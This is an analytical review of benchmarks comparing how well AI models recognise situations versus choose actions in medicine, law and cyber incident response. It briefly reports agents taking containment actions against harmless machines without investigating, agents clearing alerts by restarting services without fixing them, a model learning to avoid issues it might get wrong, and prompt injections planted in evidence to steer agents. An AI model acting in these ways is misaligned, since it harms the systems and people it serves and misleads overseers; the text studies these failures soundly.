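For drugs, an exact match scores 1. Otherwise, the score depends on how close the model's drug is to the reference drug in a standard classification: 0.8 for the same chemical subgroup, 0.6 for the same pharmacological class, 0.3 for the same therapeutic group, and 0.1 if they only act on the same body system. The answer scores zero if the model chooses the wrong type of action (starting, stopping, switching or adjusting a drug).

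Suppose doctors start amlodipine for a patient with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, and the model starts lisinopril. Both are common first choices, but amlodipine is a calcium channel blocker and lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor. These belong to different therapeutic groups, so the model scores 0.1 for picking a cardiovascular drug. If the doctors had instead switched the patient from another drug to lisinopril, and the model had submitted "start lisinopril," it would have scored zero even though it named the same drug. The iron tablets for the anemia patient score 0.8 because the two iron salts share a chemical subgroup.

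For diagnoses, the developers convert the recorded diagnosis and the model's answer to codes in the International Classification of Diseases, then list each code with all the broader categories above it. The score is twice the number of entries the two lists share, divided by the total number of entries in both. Suppose the record gives paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, and the model answers heart failure. If each diagnosis counts as four entries (the code itself, its category, its block and its chapter), the two share a block of heart diseases and the chapter on the circulatory system. This wrong diagnosis then scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, five times as much as a reasonable alternative drug.

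Procedure scores can be compared with diagnosis scores more fairly than drug scores can, because the developers use the same formula for procedures and diagnoses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.13 lower on procedures than on diagnoses, and 0.41 lower on drugs than on diagnoses.

Even that smaller difference favors diagnosis, because the model names the diagnoses last. By then it can consult the record up to discharge and has seen which treatments the doctors chose. A prescription for iron tablets, for example, strongly suggests anemia. Many of the diagnoses are also long-standing conditions, such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes, which the simulated patient can report, so the model may score well on these by doing little more than asking about medical history.

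The scoring rules only partly explain the low drug scores. GPT-5.4 chose the right type of action in 56 percent of its drug decisions. If the other 44 percent scored zero, those 56 percent must have averaged about 0.17. A drug from the right pharmacological class earns at least 0.6, so at most about three in ten of those decisions can have named a drug from the right class. This contradicts the developers' explanation that models propose a plausible class of treatment but miss the specific drug.

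This may be because hospital patients tend to have several problems at once. The interface specifies how many drugs to submit, but the developers' description of it does not mention which problem the drugs should treat. In one of their examples, a patient has severe abdominal pain from an enlarging cyst on the pancreas. The model's answer differs from the treatment in the record, with one being an opioid painkiller and the other intravenous fluids. The answer scored zero, although such a patient may well need both. A model can do badly on *ClinEnv* by failing to guess which order came next, even if its choice would have helped the patient.

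### Treatment with the diagnosis supplied

A model may choose the wrong treatment because it made the wrong diagnosis. Researchers can rule this out by giving the model the correct diagnosis. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* with MedR-Bench, a benchmark they adapted from published case reports. Models had to diagnose 957 patients. For another 496 patients, the models received the confirmed diagnosis and had to plan the treatment.

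DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025, named the right disease in 89.8 percent of cases when it had all the test results, but its treatment plans matched the reference in only 30.5 percent. Misdiagnosis cannot explain the difference. The models also made few false statements in their reasoning on the treatment cases. An automated checker that searched the web rated more than 95 percent of most models' reasoning steps as factually correct.

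However, the two figures come from different patients, so they show only a gap between the two tasks overall, not within individual cases. The reference answer for treatment was also what the doctors in the case report had done. Because one disease can have several good treatments, Qiu and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, relevant web pages along with the reference. It is unclear how many sound alternatives the judge still rejected. Doctors often publish a case because something about it was unusual, which makes their treatment harder to predict.

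The high diagnostic score also depended on someone else choosing the tests. When DeepSeek-R1 had to request them itself in a single round, it asked for only 44 percent of the tests the doctors had run, and its diagnostic accuracy fell to 71.8 percent. With several rounds, accuracy rose to 76.2 percent, but models often kept requesting results they already had or that did not exist. Ordering a test is an action, so choosing actions poorly can also make recognition worse.

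### Diagnosis and management on the same eye cases

Studies that score diagnosis and treatment on the same patients avoid comparing different cases, but they often use a different scale for each task. *Performance of large language model in cross-specialty medical scenarios* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on 50 published cases. Its median score was 10 out of 10 for both diagnosis and treatment, but the middle half of its scores ranged from 7.5 to 10 for diagnosis and from 0 to 10 for treatment. Some of that spread came from the rubric, which allowed only 0, 5 or 10 points for a treatment but could award points for the reasoning behind a partly correct diagnosis.

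*Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Diagnosis, Urgency Triage* (Mittal and Aggarwal, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on 40 written cases of eye emergencies. Each response could earn up to 2 points for the diagnosis and 3 for the management advice. Management advice earned 3 points if it was entirely correct, 2 if it was mostly correct but missed an important step or detail, 1 if it left out something significantly important, and 0 if it was wrong or harmful. ChatGPT-5 averaged 1.85 of 2 points for diagnosis (92.5%) but only 2.25 of 3 for management (75%).

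The table converts the scores to percentages in three ways, using the error counts in the paper.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: share of possible points | 92.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Management: share of possible points | 75.0% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Diagnosis: cases with full marks | 85.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Management: cases with full marks | 42.5% | 60.0% | 47.5% |
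| Management: cases with at least 2 of 3 points | 87.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% |

Models earn a smaller share of the available points for management than for diagnosis, by 8 to 18 percentage points. The gap in how often they earn full marks is larger, at 23 to 43 percentage points. But they give at least mostly correct management advice as often as they give fully correct diagnoses, or slightly more often.

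ChatGPT-5 had 34 fully correct diagnoses but only 17 fully correct management plans on the same cases, so in at least 17 cases it diagnosed the patient correctly but gave an incomplete plan. The minimum is 9 cases for Gemini and 16 for Claude. Seriously deficient plans, which scored 0 or 1 point, were much rarer, with 5 from ChatGPT-5, 3 from Gemini and 5 from Claude. Each model had at least that many imperfect diagnoses, so all of these plans could have followed from diagnostic errors. The study therefore shows that incomplete plans were common after correct diagnoses, but it doesn't show that seriously deficient plans were.

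Mittal and Aggarwal wrote the cases and the scoring rules themselves, and the scoring was not blind to which model had answered. They describe the cases as fairly stereotypical, which probably helped the models, especially with diagnosis. The difference was reversed on the hearing-care cases in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, where recommendations averaged 90 out of 100 and diagnostic reasoning averaged 68.

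*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 eye-care cases and looked for potential harm in their responses. Four were companies' flagship models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each response with notes by expert ophthalmologists. The flagship models got 90.8 percent of diagnoses right, yet 22.5 percent of their responses were potentially harmful. Since only 9.2 percent of the responses had a wrong diagnosis, at least 13.3 percent combined a correct diagnosis with potentially harmful content.

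That minimum depends on the judge. When OpenAI's o4-mini graded the same responses, it rated 12 percent of diagnoses wrong and 33.2 percent of responses potentially harmful, which raises the minimum to 21.2 percent. The two judges agreed closely on whether a diagnosis was correct, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their kappa was only 0.35 on whether a management plan was complete. Misaghi and colleagues point out that doctors who agree on a diagnosis may also manage the condition differently, depending on local practice and resources.

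The judges counted missing diagnostic considerations as well as bad treatment choices toward this potential harm. Omissions alone accounted for 44.5 percent of the harmful responses from individual models. The prompt allowed only five next steps of one sentence each, so models had to leave things out.

The researchers also had groups of four models answer each case separately and rank one another's answers, after which one model wrote a joint response. For the flagship group, this raised diagnostic accuracy to 95 percent and cut the rate of potential harm to 10 percent. At least 5 percent of responses still combined a correct diagnosis with potentially harmful content, down from at least 13.3 percent. The other models could evidently supply or correct much of what one model omitted or got wrong.

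### The right step in the reasoning but not in the decision

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for a gap within single responses about cancer care. Its benchmark has 1,586 items based on the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centers, and 419 based on published reports of colorectal cancer. Each item describes a patient at a decision point. The model explains its reasoning and then either commits to a next step or asks for more information. A rule-based program, rather than a language model, compares the response with the reference answer.

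The nine models did poorly. The best on the guideline items, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 37.2 percent of them correctly, and 42 percent of all items were not solved by any model. The researchers defined the "knowledge-to-action gap" as the share of items in which a model's reasoning contained the reference next step but its overall answer was incorrect. The gap ranged from 3.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1 percent for Qwen 3.6-Plus.

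A model can mention the right treatment without recommending it. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap often appeared when a guideline allowed two or three treatments and the model listed them all, including the right one, then asked for more information. For example, the guidelines allow two chemotherapy combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX, after surgery for stage III colon cancer. The choice depends on the patient's other illnesses, tolerance of one of the drugs and preferences about the length of treatment. If the case omits these details, a model that names both combinations and asks for the details has not failed to act on what it knows.

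The paper is inconsistent about what such items require. According to its methods section, the model must select the option that fits the patient, but its discussion counts the same 920 items among those in which the model should request more information before acting. If the discussion is correct, then in some of the responses behind the gap the model was right to ask and fell short only in what it asked for.

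GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gaps, but they were not better at deciding. They chose a course of action instead of asking for information much more often than the other seven models did.

| | Chose a course of action | Unsafe or premature commitments | Correct on guideline items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.0% | 20.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33.0% | 20.9% | 15.8% |
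| Other seven models | 5.2–9.0% | 4.2–7.7% | 23.0–37.2% |

The gap grows when a model lists the right treatment but asks a question instead of choosing it, and not when a model commits to the wrong treatment without mentioning the right one, although the second error may do more harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to ask for further evidence 155 times, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did so only 4 times. Between the two versions, premature treatment choices rose from 48 to 173, and accuracy on the guideline items fell from 23.0 to 15.8 percent.

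The gap is also a share of all items, so a model that seldom identifies the right step can have only a small gap. A fairer measure would be how often a model acts correctly when it has identified the right step. Dividing a model's correct answers by the sum of its correct answers and its gap gives a rough estimate of this rate, about 84 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 78 percent for Qwen 3.6-Plus. Qwen's gap is three times as large as Gemini's, but its rate is only six percentage points lower, and it got twice as many guideline items right.

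Zhang and colleagues suggest closing the gap by rewarding models during training for declining to commit when appropriate. That might reduce premature treatment, but it would not help a model that already names the right step but does not take it.

In most of the failures, the scoring program did not find the right next step anywhere in the reasoning. Even for Qwen 3.6-Plus, the gap accounts for only about one in eight of the answers that were not correct. The models struggled most when they had to work out which part of a guideline applied. For instance, when a breast cancer patient develops brain metastases, the section on those metastases applies rather than the one on drug treatment for the whole body. The best score on such transfers within a guideline was 14 percent, while seven of the nine models scored above 40 percent when a guideline permitted several options at one point. Deciding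 which section applies partly means recognizing the patient's situation, so some of these failures may have begun before the choice of treatment.

The reference answers are more reliable for the guideline items than for the case reports. Two oncologists reviewed 80 of the items that no model had solved, and both rejected the reference answer for only two. But just three of the 80 came from the case reports, where the reference answer is the treatment the patient's doctors prescribed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that published cases overrepresent unusual and experimental treatment. A model could therefore fail a case-report item only because it recommended standard care. The share of items that no model solved was 66 percent for the case reports and 36 percent for the guidelines.

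## Naming a legal issue and proposing a remedy

Part of the difficulty with the cancer guidelines was working out which section applied to the patient. Lawyers treat this as a separate step. Law students learn to analyze a dispute by IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). *MASLegalBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal reasoning, defines these as the legal question, the relevant law, its application to the facts, and the final outcome. All four are recognition, since even the conclusion only states who is in the right. The lawyer chooses an action afterward, when advising the client what to do.

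### From the issue to a remedy

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) tested models on a hypothetical consumer dispute. A customer finds an insect in her drink at a hotel, falls ill and wants compensation. The hotel denies her allegations.

The issues are whether the hotel served her a defective product and whether the drink made her ill. The rule is India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019, which entitles consumers to compensation for defective goods and deficient services. A drink with an insect in it is clearly defective, but the hotel disputes her account, and something else could have made her ill. If her evidence shows that the drink was defective and made her ill, the hotel owes her compensation.

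She still has to decide what to do. She could complain to the hotel, send it a formal legal notice, call a consumer helpline, or file a case with the district consumer commission within two years. To win a case, she needs evidence such as the bill, a photograph and medical records. A case would also take time and might require paying a lawyer, so filing one makes little sense if all she wants is an apology and a refund.

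Suppose the hotel offers her 8,000 rupees to settle. Winning would bring her 30,000 rupees, and pursuing the case would cost her 5,000 whether she wins or loses. With medical records, she has a 50 percent chance of winning, so the case is worth 10,000 rupees on average and she should turn the offer down, provided she can afford the risk. Without them, her chance falls to 30 percent, the case is worth 4,000, and she should settle. The issue and the rule are the same either way. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) makes a related criticism of IRAC, which has no letter for the facts and so leaves out evaluating evidence.

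### Scores for each step

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) replaces the conclusion with a proposed remedy and scores each step separately. Its pilot benchmark covers the right to water. One scenario describes an informal settlement where the public taps are often dry and water from private wells is unsafe and exorbitantly priced. Each scenario has sub-scenarios that each raise a particular legal question, such as whether the state has spent too little on the settlement's water supply.

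For each sub-scenario, models answered two multiple-choice questions about the type of violation and one about which rule applied. They also ranked a set of rules by authority and relevance and proposed remedies in their own words.

| Share correct | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue, first question | 52.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% | 39.4% |
| Issue, second question | 67.5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 51.9% |
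| Rule recall | 71.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 49.4% |
| Rule application (ranking) | 22.5% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 2.5% |
| Proposed remedies | 55.0% | 52.0% | 63.0% | 53.1% |

These scores don't show that models name issues better than they propose remedies. GPT-5's average on the two issue questions was about five points higher than its remedy score. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 did about equally well on both, and Qwen 3.5-9B, a much smaller model, did better on remedies.

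The formats also differ, which can shift scores considerably, as it did in the triage tests. The remedy score is also a weak measure. A program converted the model's remedies and the reference remedies into vectors that represent their meaning, and counted the answer as correct if the two were similar enough. A generic list of measures to improve water supply might pass even if it did not suit the state or residents involved.

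To set the pass mark, two people rated 40 answers on how well each covered the reference remedies. Their ratings tended to rise and fall together (rank correlation 0.42), but the two raters agreed on which answers were good enough barely more often than chance (kappa 0.02). The program's agreement with the human ratings was also low on answers the team had not used to set the pass mark (kappa 0.12).

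The low scores for rule application are weak evidence of whether models can apply law to facts. The reference rankings put binding treaties above non-binding guidance, and Thais and colleagues acknowledge that the task goes only slightly beyond recalling rules. They also warn that misidentifying the issue leads to mistakes in the remedies. That is plausible, but to show it they would have to compare the remedies models proposed when they identified the issue correctly with those they proposed when they did not.

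*LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese legal benchmark, uses only multiple-choice questions, so mixed formats can't explain differences between its scores. All 12 models tested, which date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, did worse at applying the law than at understanding it. DeepSeek-R1, the best overall, scored 67 percent on understanding and 46 percent on application. Legal professionals averaged 89 percent on both, which suggests that the application questions were not simply harder. But this is only a task-level gap, and both sets of questions concern what the law requires more than what a client should do.

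### How people rate legal advice

Hemrajani evaluated advice by having fifty advanced law students rate the work of five models and a junior lawyer with one year of experience. The students scored each piece from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, without knowing that a person had written some of it. The models date from April 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

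Claude 3 received the highest average ratings for issue-spotting, and the lawyer received the lowest. GPT-4 ranked first for advice, and the lawyer was again last. Eighteen students thought a human had written GPT-4's advice, while 16 thought a human had written the lawyer's.

The models therefore showed no particular weakness in advice, but neither task was very demanding. For issue-spotting, they summarized documents in which both sides had already set out their positions. For advice, they wrote an email explaining to the client the remedies that the task specified, including a legal notice, the helpline and the online filing portal. When the task was to find relevant earlier cases, the lawyer did best, and every case the models cited was either invented or inapplicable.

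The students also criticized some of the lawyer's work for being too brief, so the ratings may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. Experts' ratings have similar problems. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (Khera, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) found that patent experts cared more about clarity and legal rationale than correctness. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates judged which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

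An overall rating doesn't show whether a weak legal answer misidentified the issue, misstated the law or gave bad advice. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), for example, a professional lawyer scored four models' answers to 50 legal questions, with averages from 3.38 for Llama 3 to 4.25 for GPT-4.1 mini. A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), examiners marked judgments that models wrote for a Polish legal qualification. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, yet the examiners praised the style and language.

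### Finding the issues in real litigation

Some tests make it easy to overestimate how well models spot legal issues, because they name the issue to look for. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains that issue-spotting in LegalBench, a widely used collection of legal tasks, means deciding whether a set of facts raises a particular legal question. A lawyer with a new client has to identify the question without that help.

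Even these simpler judgments can depend on wording. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small and medium-sized open models with many versions of the same question. In one example, a person wants to know whom to sue in small claims court after a national chain closed its local store. The model answered yes both when asked whether this was a question about courts and when asked to confirm that it was not. Kim and colleagues found that models could have high average accuracy and still answer every version correctly in almost none of the cases.

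*LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a more realistic version of the task, using 430 Chinese civil cases. The models read the claim and the defense and had to list the issues in dispute. For example, a buyer claims that a defective freezer caused losses, and the seller denies that the freezer was defective, that it caused the losses and that the seller was at fault. Legal experts had identified 1,303 issues across the cases, or about three per case.

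The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an F1 score of 0.70, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.54. Giving GPT-5.2 five common issues from similar types of dispute raised its score to 0.63, so it probably struggled partly because it didn't know what to look for. Giving it definitions and step-by-step instructions instead lowered its score from 0.54 to 0.48.

Models also had to classify each issue. Among the issues GPT-5.2 had identified correctly, it scored 0.97 at the broadest level, which separates questions of law, fact and procedure. It scored 0.51 at the most detailed level, which distinguishes, for example, causation from fault. Such distinctions can affect the choice of remedy. A dispute over how much the seller owes may be worth settling, but a defense that bars the claim could make suing pointless.

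The scores are approximate. GPT-4o reconstructed the claims and defenses from the judges' accounts because the original filings are hard to obtain. Another model decided whether each predicted issue matched one on the experts' list, and in a check it agreed with human judgments about 85 percent of the time. Lawyers can also divide the same dispute into broader or narrower issues. Even so, the results suggest that many wrong remedies in real litigation would begin with an issue the model had missed or misunderstood, and so would not be case-level gaps.

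### Right issue, wrong conclusion

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, come closest to measuring a case-level gap in law. They converted Korean court judgments into trees of issues. For each issue, they checked whether a model raised it and whether the model reached the court's conclusion. Two groups of lawyers who marked the same responses agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

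One case concerned an insurance policy that paid for deaths from accidents with an external cause. OpenAI's o3 identified the right question, but a paramedic's report misled it into concluding that the person had choked. A weaker model did not list the conditions that make a death an insured accident. Both kinds of error made models more likely to get the larger question wrong. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 5.71 out of 10.

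Lee and colleagues then trained a small model with these scores as its reward. The model's conclusions became more accurate, but it raised fewer of the relevant issues, probably because it learned to avoid those it might get wrong.

Predicting a court's order is different from giving advice, since the order does not settle whether the family should have sued or accepted an offer. A model that applies the law soundly usually reaches the right outcome. In one set of 6,959 answers to German legal problems in *BenGER* (2026), only 16 applied the law soundly but reached the wrong outcome. Any large gap between recognition and action is therefore more likely to be between the legal conclusion and the advice.

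*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task closer to giving legal advice. Models interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. The 461 disputes came from Chinese and American court opinions. Legal experts wrote the marking criteria, which covered legal issues, remedies and evidence. A panel of models applied them and, in a check, agreed with legal experts on 95.5 percent of items.

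GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, covered 84 percent of the facts but treated only 58 percent correctly, and it met 54 percent of the criteria for resolving the issues. It therefore covered but mishandled at least a quarter of the facts, for example by presenting a client's disputed belief as established. This is a failure to interpret facts, a step that usually comes before choosing a remedy.

In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6's memo covered 95 percent of the facts, and the interview supported everything in it, but the memo met none of the criteria for resolving the issues. The model accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first asking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. If none did, a claim for unpaid wages would probably fail.

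Models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or gave short, reluctant answers, although such clients may need the most help. Performance fell less when clients challenged the model.

None of these studies measures how often a model identifies the legal issue in a client's dispute but recommends the wrong remedy, so there is no legal equivalent of the case in which a chatbot identified diabetic ketoacidosis but advised waiting.

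### Citing a case when none fits

There is better evidence about a narrower legal action, citing an earlier case to support an argument. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support.

Demir tested models on 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model picks that case's holding (what the court decided) from five options. In a second version, Demir added the option "none of these" and replaced the correct holding in 1,670 passages with a similar one from another case. The table shows results for three of the six language models and two of the four "decision models," which return a probability for each option instead of text.

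| | Accuracy, original version | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a correct holding was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev (decision model) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Pplx-decider was about as accurate as Gemini 3.8 Flash in the original version, where the right holding was available, but it picked a wrong holding much more often when there was no right one. The language models used little or no reasoning, and Demir tried only one prompt for them, so more reasoning or a different prompt might lead them to pick wrong holdings less often.

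Some of these errors are failures of recognition, since a model may mistake a similar holding for the right one. But pplx-decider's probabilities contained more information than its answers did. About 89 percent of the time, it gave "none" a higher probability for a random passage with no correct holding than for a random passage with one. Much of its trouble therefore came from the threshold at which it chose "none," as with the chatbots in psychiatric triage.

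A wrong citation can end up in a court filing and lead to sanctions, while an unnecessary "none" wastes some of a lawyer's time. Suppose the wrong citation is five times as bad, and either the model's best candidate is right or no candidate is. By the rule from decision theory, the model should then cite its best candidate only if that candidate is more than 5/6 (about 83 percent) likely to be right.

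Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed, and otherwise sending the passage to a person. On the passages set aside for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent. Unnecessary reviews, in which the correct holding had been among the options, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. If both errors count equally, the total per 100 passages rises slightly, from 21.4 to 22.1. If a wrong citation counts five times as much as an unnecessary review, the weighted total falls from 95.0 to 59.7.

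## Detecting and responding to cyberattacks and system failures

A security team often has to act while an attack is still under way, without the time a lawyer has to look up a doubtful citation. Its countermeasures can also shut down the systems it is trying to protect. Engineers who run online services face a similar risk when the trouble comes from a fault rather than an intruder.

### From alert to repair

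Suppose monitoring software at an online pharmacy raises an alert because the server that takes orders is working unusually hard and contacting an unknown address. An analyst first classifies the alert as an attack or a false alarm. In this case, an intruder has installed software that uses the server to mine cryptocurrency, so it is an attack. The analyst then investigates how the intruder got in and how far they got, and finds one stolen password and no sign of trouble on other machines. The next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from continuing or spreading. The last step is repair, which means removing the intruder's software, closing the way in and returning the service to normal. Classification and investigation involve recognizing the situation, while containment and repair require choosing what to do about it.

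The pharmacy could contain the attack by cutting the server off from the network, but that would stop all orders for the rest of the day and cost $120,000. It could instead lock the stolen account, block the unknown address and clean the server overnight. The mining itself costs only a few hundred dollars in electricity, but suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the intruder has another way in and steals customer data before the cleanup, which would cost $2 million. The expected loss from waiting is then about $40,000, a third of the cost of isolating the server. Isolation makes sense only if the risk of theft is above 6 percent. A model that isolates the server because it correctly labeled the alert "malicious" has chosen the wrong action.

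*PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of defensive agents, distinguishes recognizing suspicious behavior from deciding when it is safe to act on it. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a test in which agents would have to justify containment by its effects on data security, availability and business continuity. Most existing tests cover only part of this.

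### Recognizing an attack in system logs

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on 51 scenarios. The models read system logs, which record which programs ran, which files they used and which machines they contacted. One task was to classify an alert as an attack or a false alarm. The other three were to find where an intruder had secured lasting access, moved to another machine or copied data out.

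The researchers simulated 25 of the scenarios and took the rest from a public dataset. They split long logs into segments that fit into a model's input. The table combines classification results from both sources, using a condensed log format.

| | Attacks detected (of 10) | Harmless segments flagged (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 15 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12 (7%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 24 (14%) |
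| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 133 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 134 (81%) |

The detection rates overstate the models' ability to detect attacks, because a model got credit for an attack if it flagged any segment of the log. A model that flagged 80 percent of segments at random would almost never miss an attack whose log had five segments. The two Gemini models' perfect detection rates are therefore weak evidence that they could tell attacks from normal activity.

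Even GPT-5's lower false-alarm rate could overwhelm a security team. In the public dataset, it raised 12 false alarms on logs from ten harmless scenarios, which covered less than seven minutes of activity in total. But half of those scenarios were false alarms from another detection program, so they were probably harder to classify than ordinary activity.

A model's ranking also depended on the task. GPT-5 found all 7 cases of data theft and raised only 3 false alarms, but it found 2 of the 24 moves to another machine. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 12 of the 24 and raised 41 false alarms.

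Log format can also affect accuracy. Eight classification scenarios, three of them attacks, came both as raw logs and in the condensed format. GPT-5 mini classified all eight correctly from the raw logs but caught none of the attacks in the condensed format. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the condensed format, classifying all eight correctly. Three attacks are too few to show which format is better in general.

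A different threshold for detecting attacks would not have helped the models much, whereas in the psychiatric triage tests, much of the chatbots' error came from where they drew the line between levels of urgency. The models rated suspicion as low, medium or high, and Anand and colleagues counted only "high" as an attack. When they also counted "medium," most models raised more false alarms, often without finding any additional attacks.

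The researchers examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on names. For example, both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as evidence that someone was covering their tracks. The researchers thought four of the 19 were hard to judge without knowing more about the organization. A security team may know that its own administrators set up a task like "clear_logs", which a model can't determine from the log alone.

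### Containing the attack and sparing everything else

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests whether agents responding to a simulated cyberattack contain the right target. In each incident, an attacker advances through a fixed series of stages while the agent reads logs, alerts and emails. The agent has 15 steps to investigate, isolate machines, block internet domains, reset accounts and file a report. Some of the evidence contains prompt injections, text that an attacker plants to manipulate a model that reads it. A program scores what the agent does rather than what it writes.

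Four models each worked through 40 incidents. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| | Contained something | Contained at least one harmless target | Share of incidents with containment that hit a harmless target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75.0% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 72% |

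Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as more restrained than GPT-5.2. Sonnet took its first containment action at step 10.6 on average, compared with step 4.1 for GPT-5.2. But when Sonnet contained anything, it contained a harmless target nearly as often as the other models did. Its overall rate of such errors was lower mostly because it contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents, which the scoring did not penalize even though a real attack was in progress.

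According to Barnes, every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted, so the problem was restraint rather than detection. But the paper gives no separate scores for identification, and an agent can identify the real intruder while wrongly believing that a second, harmless machine is also compromised. Isolating that machine would then result from a recognition error. To show a gap between recognition and action in individual cases, the test would have to ask the agent about each target before it acted.

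Agents often took containment actions without investigating first. Depending on the model, they had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38 to 54 percent of these actions. Prompt injections probably explain only some of the mistakes, since the most effective kind succeeded 15 to 25 percent of the time. The figures are rough because the paper reports 20 scenarios at the tested difficulty in one place and 40 in another.

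*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared automatic containment with human review in a simulation, using one model's verdicts on 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. In the automatic version, the system isolated anything the model classified as malicious with at least 80 percent confidence, closed alerts classified as benign and sent the rest to a person. This cut the median time to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day, but the system contained only 17 attacks.

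The automatic system took 16 containment actions a day, and 2 of them hit harmless targets, such as an engineer working during an incident. When the system required 95 percent confidence, it took 14 actions a day, and 1.3 of them still hit harmless targets. Closing an alert is also an action, and the system missed some attacks because the model mistook them for harmless activity and the system closed the alerts before anyone saw them.

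### Finding a fault and repairing it

Tests of system failures have produced better evidence of a gap. In these tests, which include the 2025 benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench, researchers deliberately break a running online service and ask an agent to find the cause and restore the service. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIOpsLab treats detection, localization, analysis of the cause and mitigation (restoring the service) as separate problems. Its scores can therefore reveal only a task-level gap. ITBench counts a problem as solved when the alert clears, but *SREGym* notes that in 8 of 18 such problems, an agent could clear the alert by repeatedly restarting parts of the system without fixing anything.

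In *SREGym*, the agent diagnoses one of 90 failures and then tries to restore the service. A language model grades the diagnosis with a checklist, and a program checks whether the service was restored. The language model's grades matched an expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The table shows results from runs without unrelated disturbances. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents, while Stratus was built for operations work.

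| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Failed repair after a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 23.8% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 10.8% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 32.1% |

The average scores show no consistent gap between the two tasks, since only Codex did worse at repair than at diagnosis. One reason is that agents sometimes restored systems they had misdiagnosed. The last column shows a gap within individual cases, in about one in nine to one in three runs.

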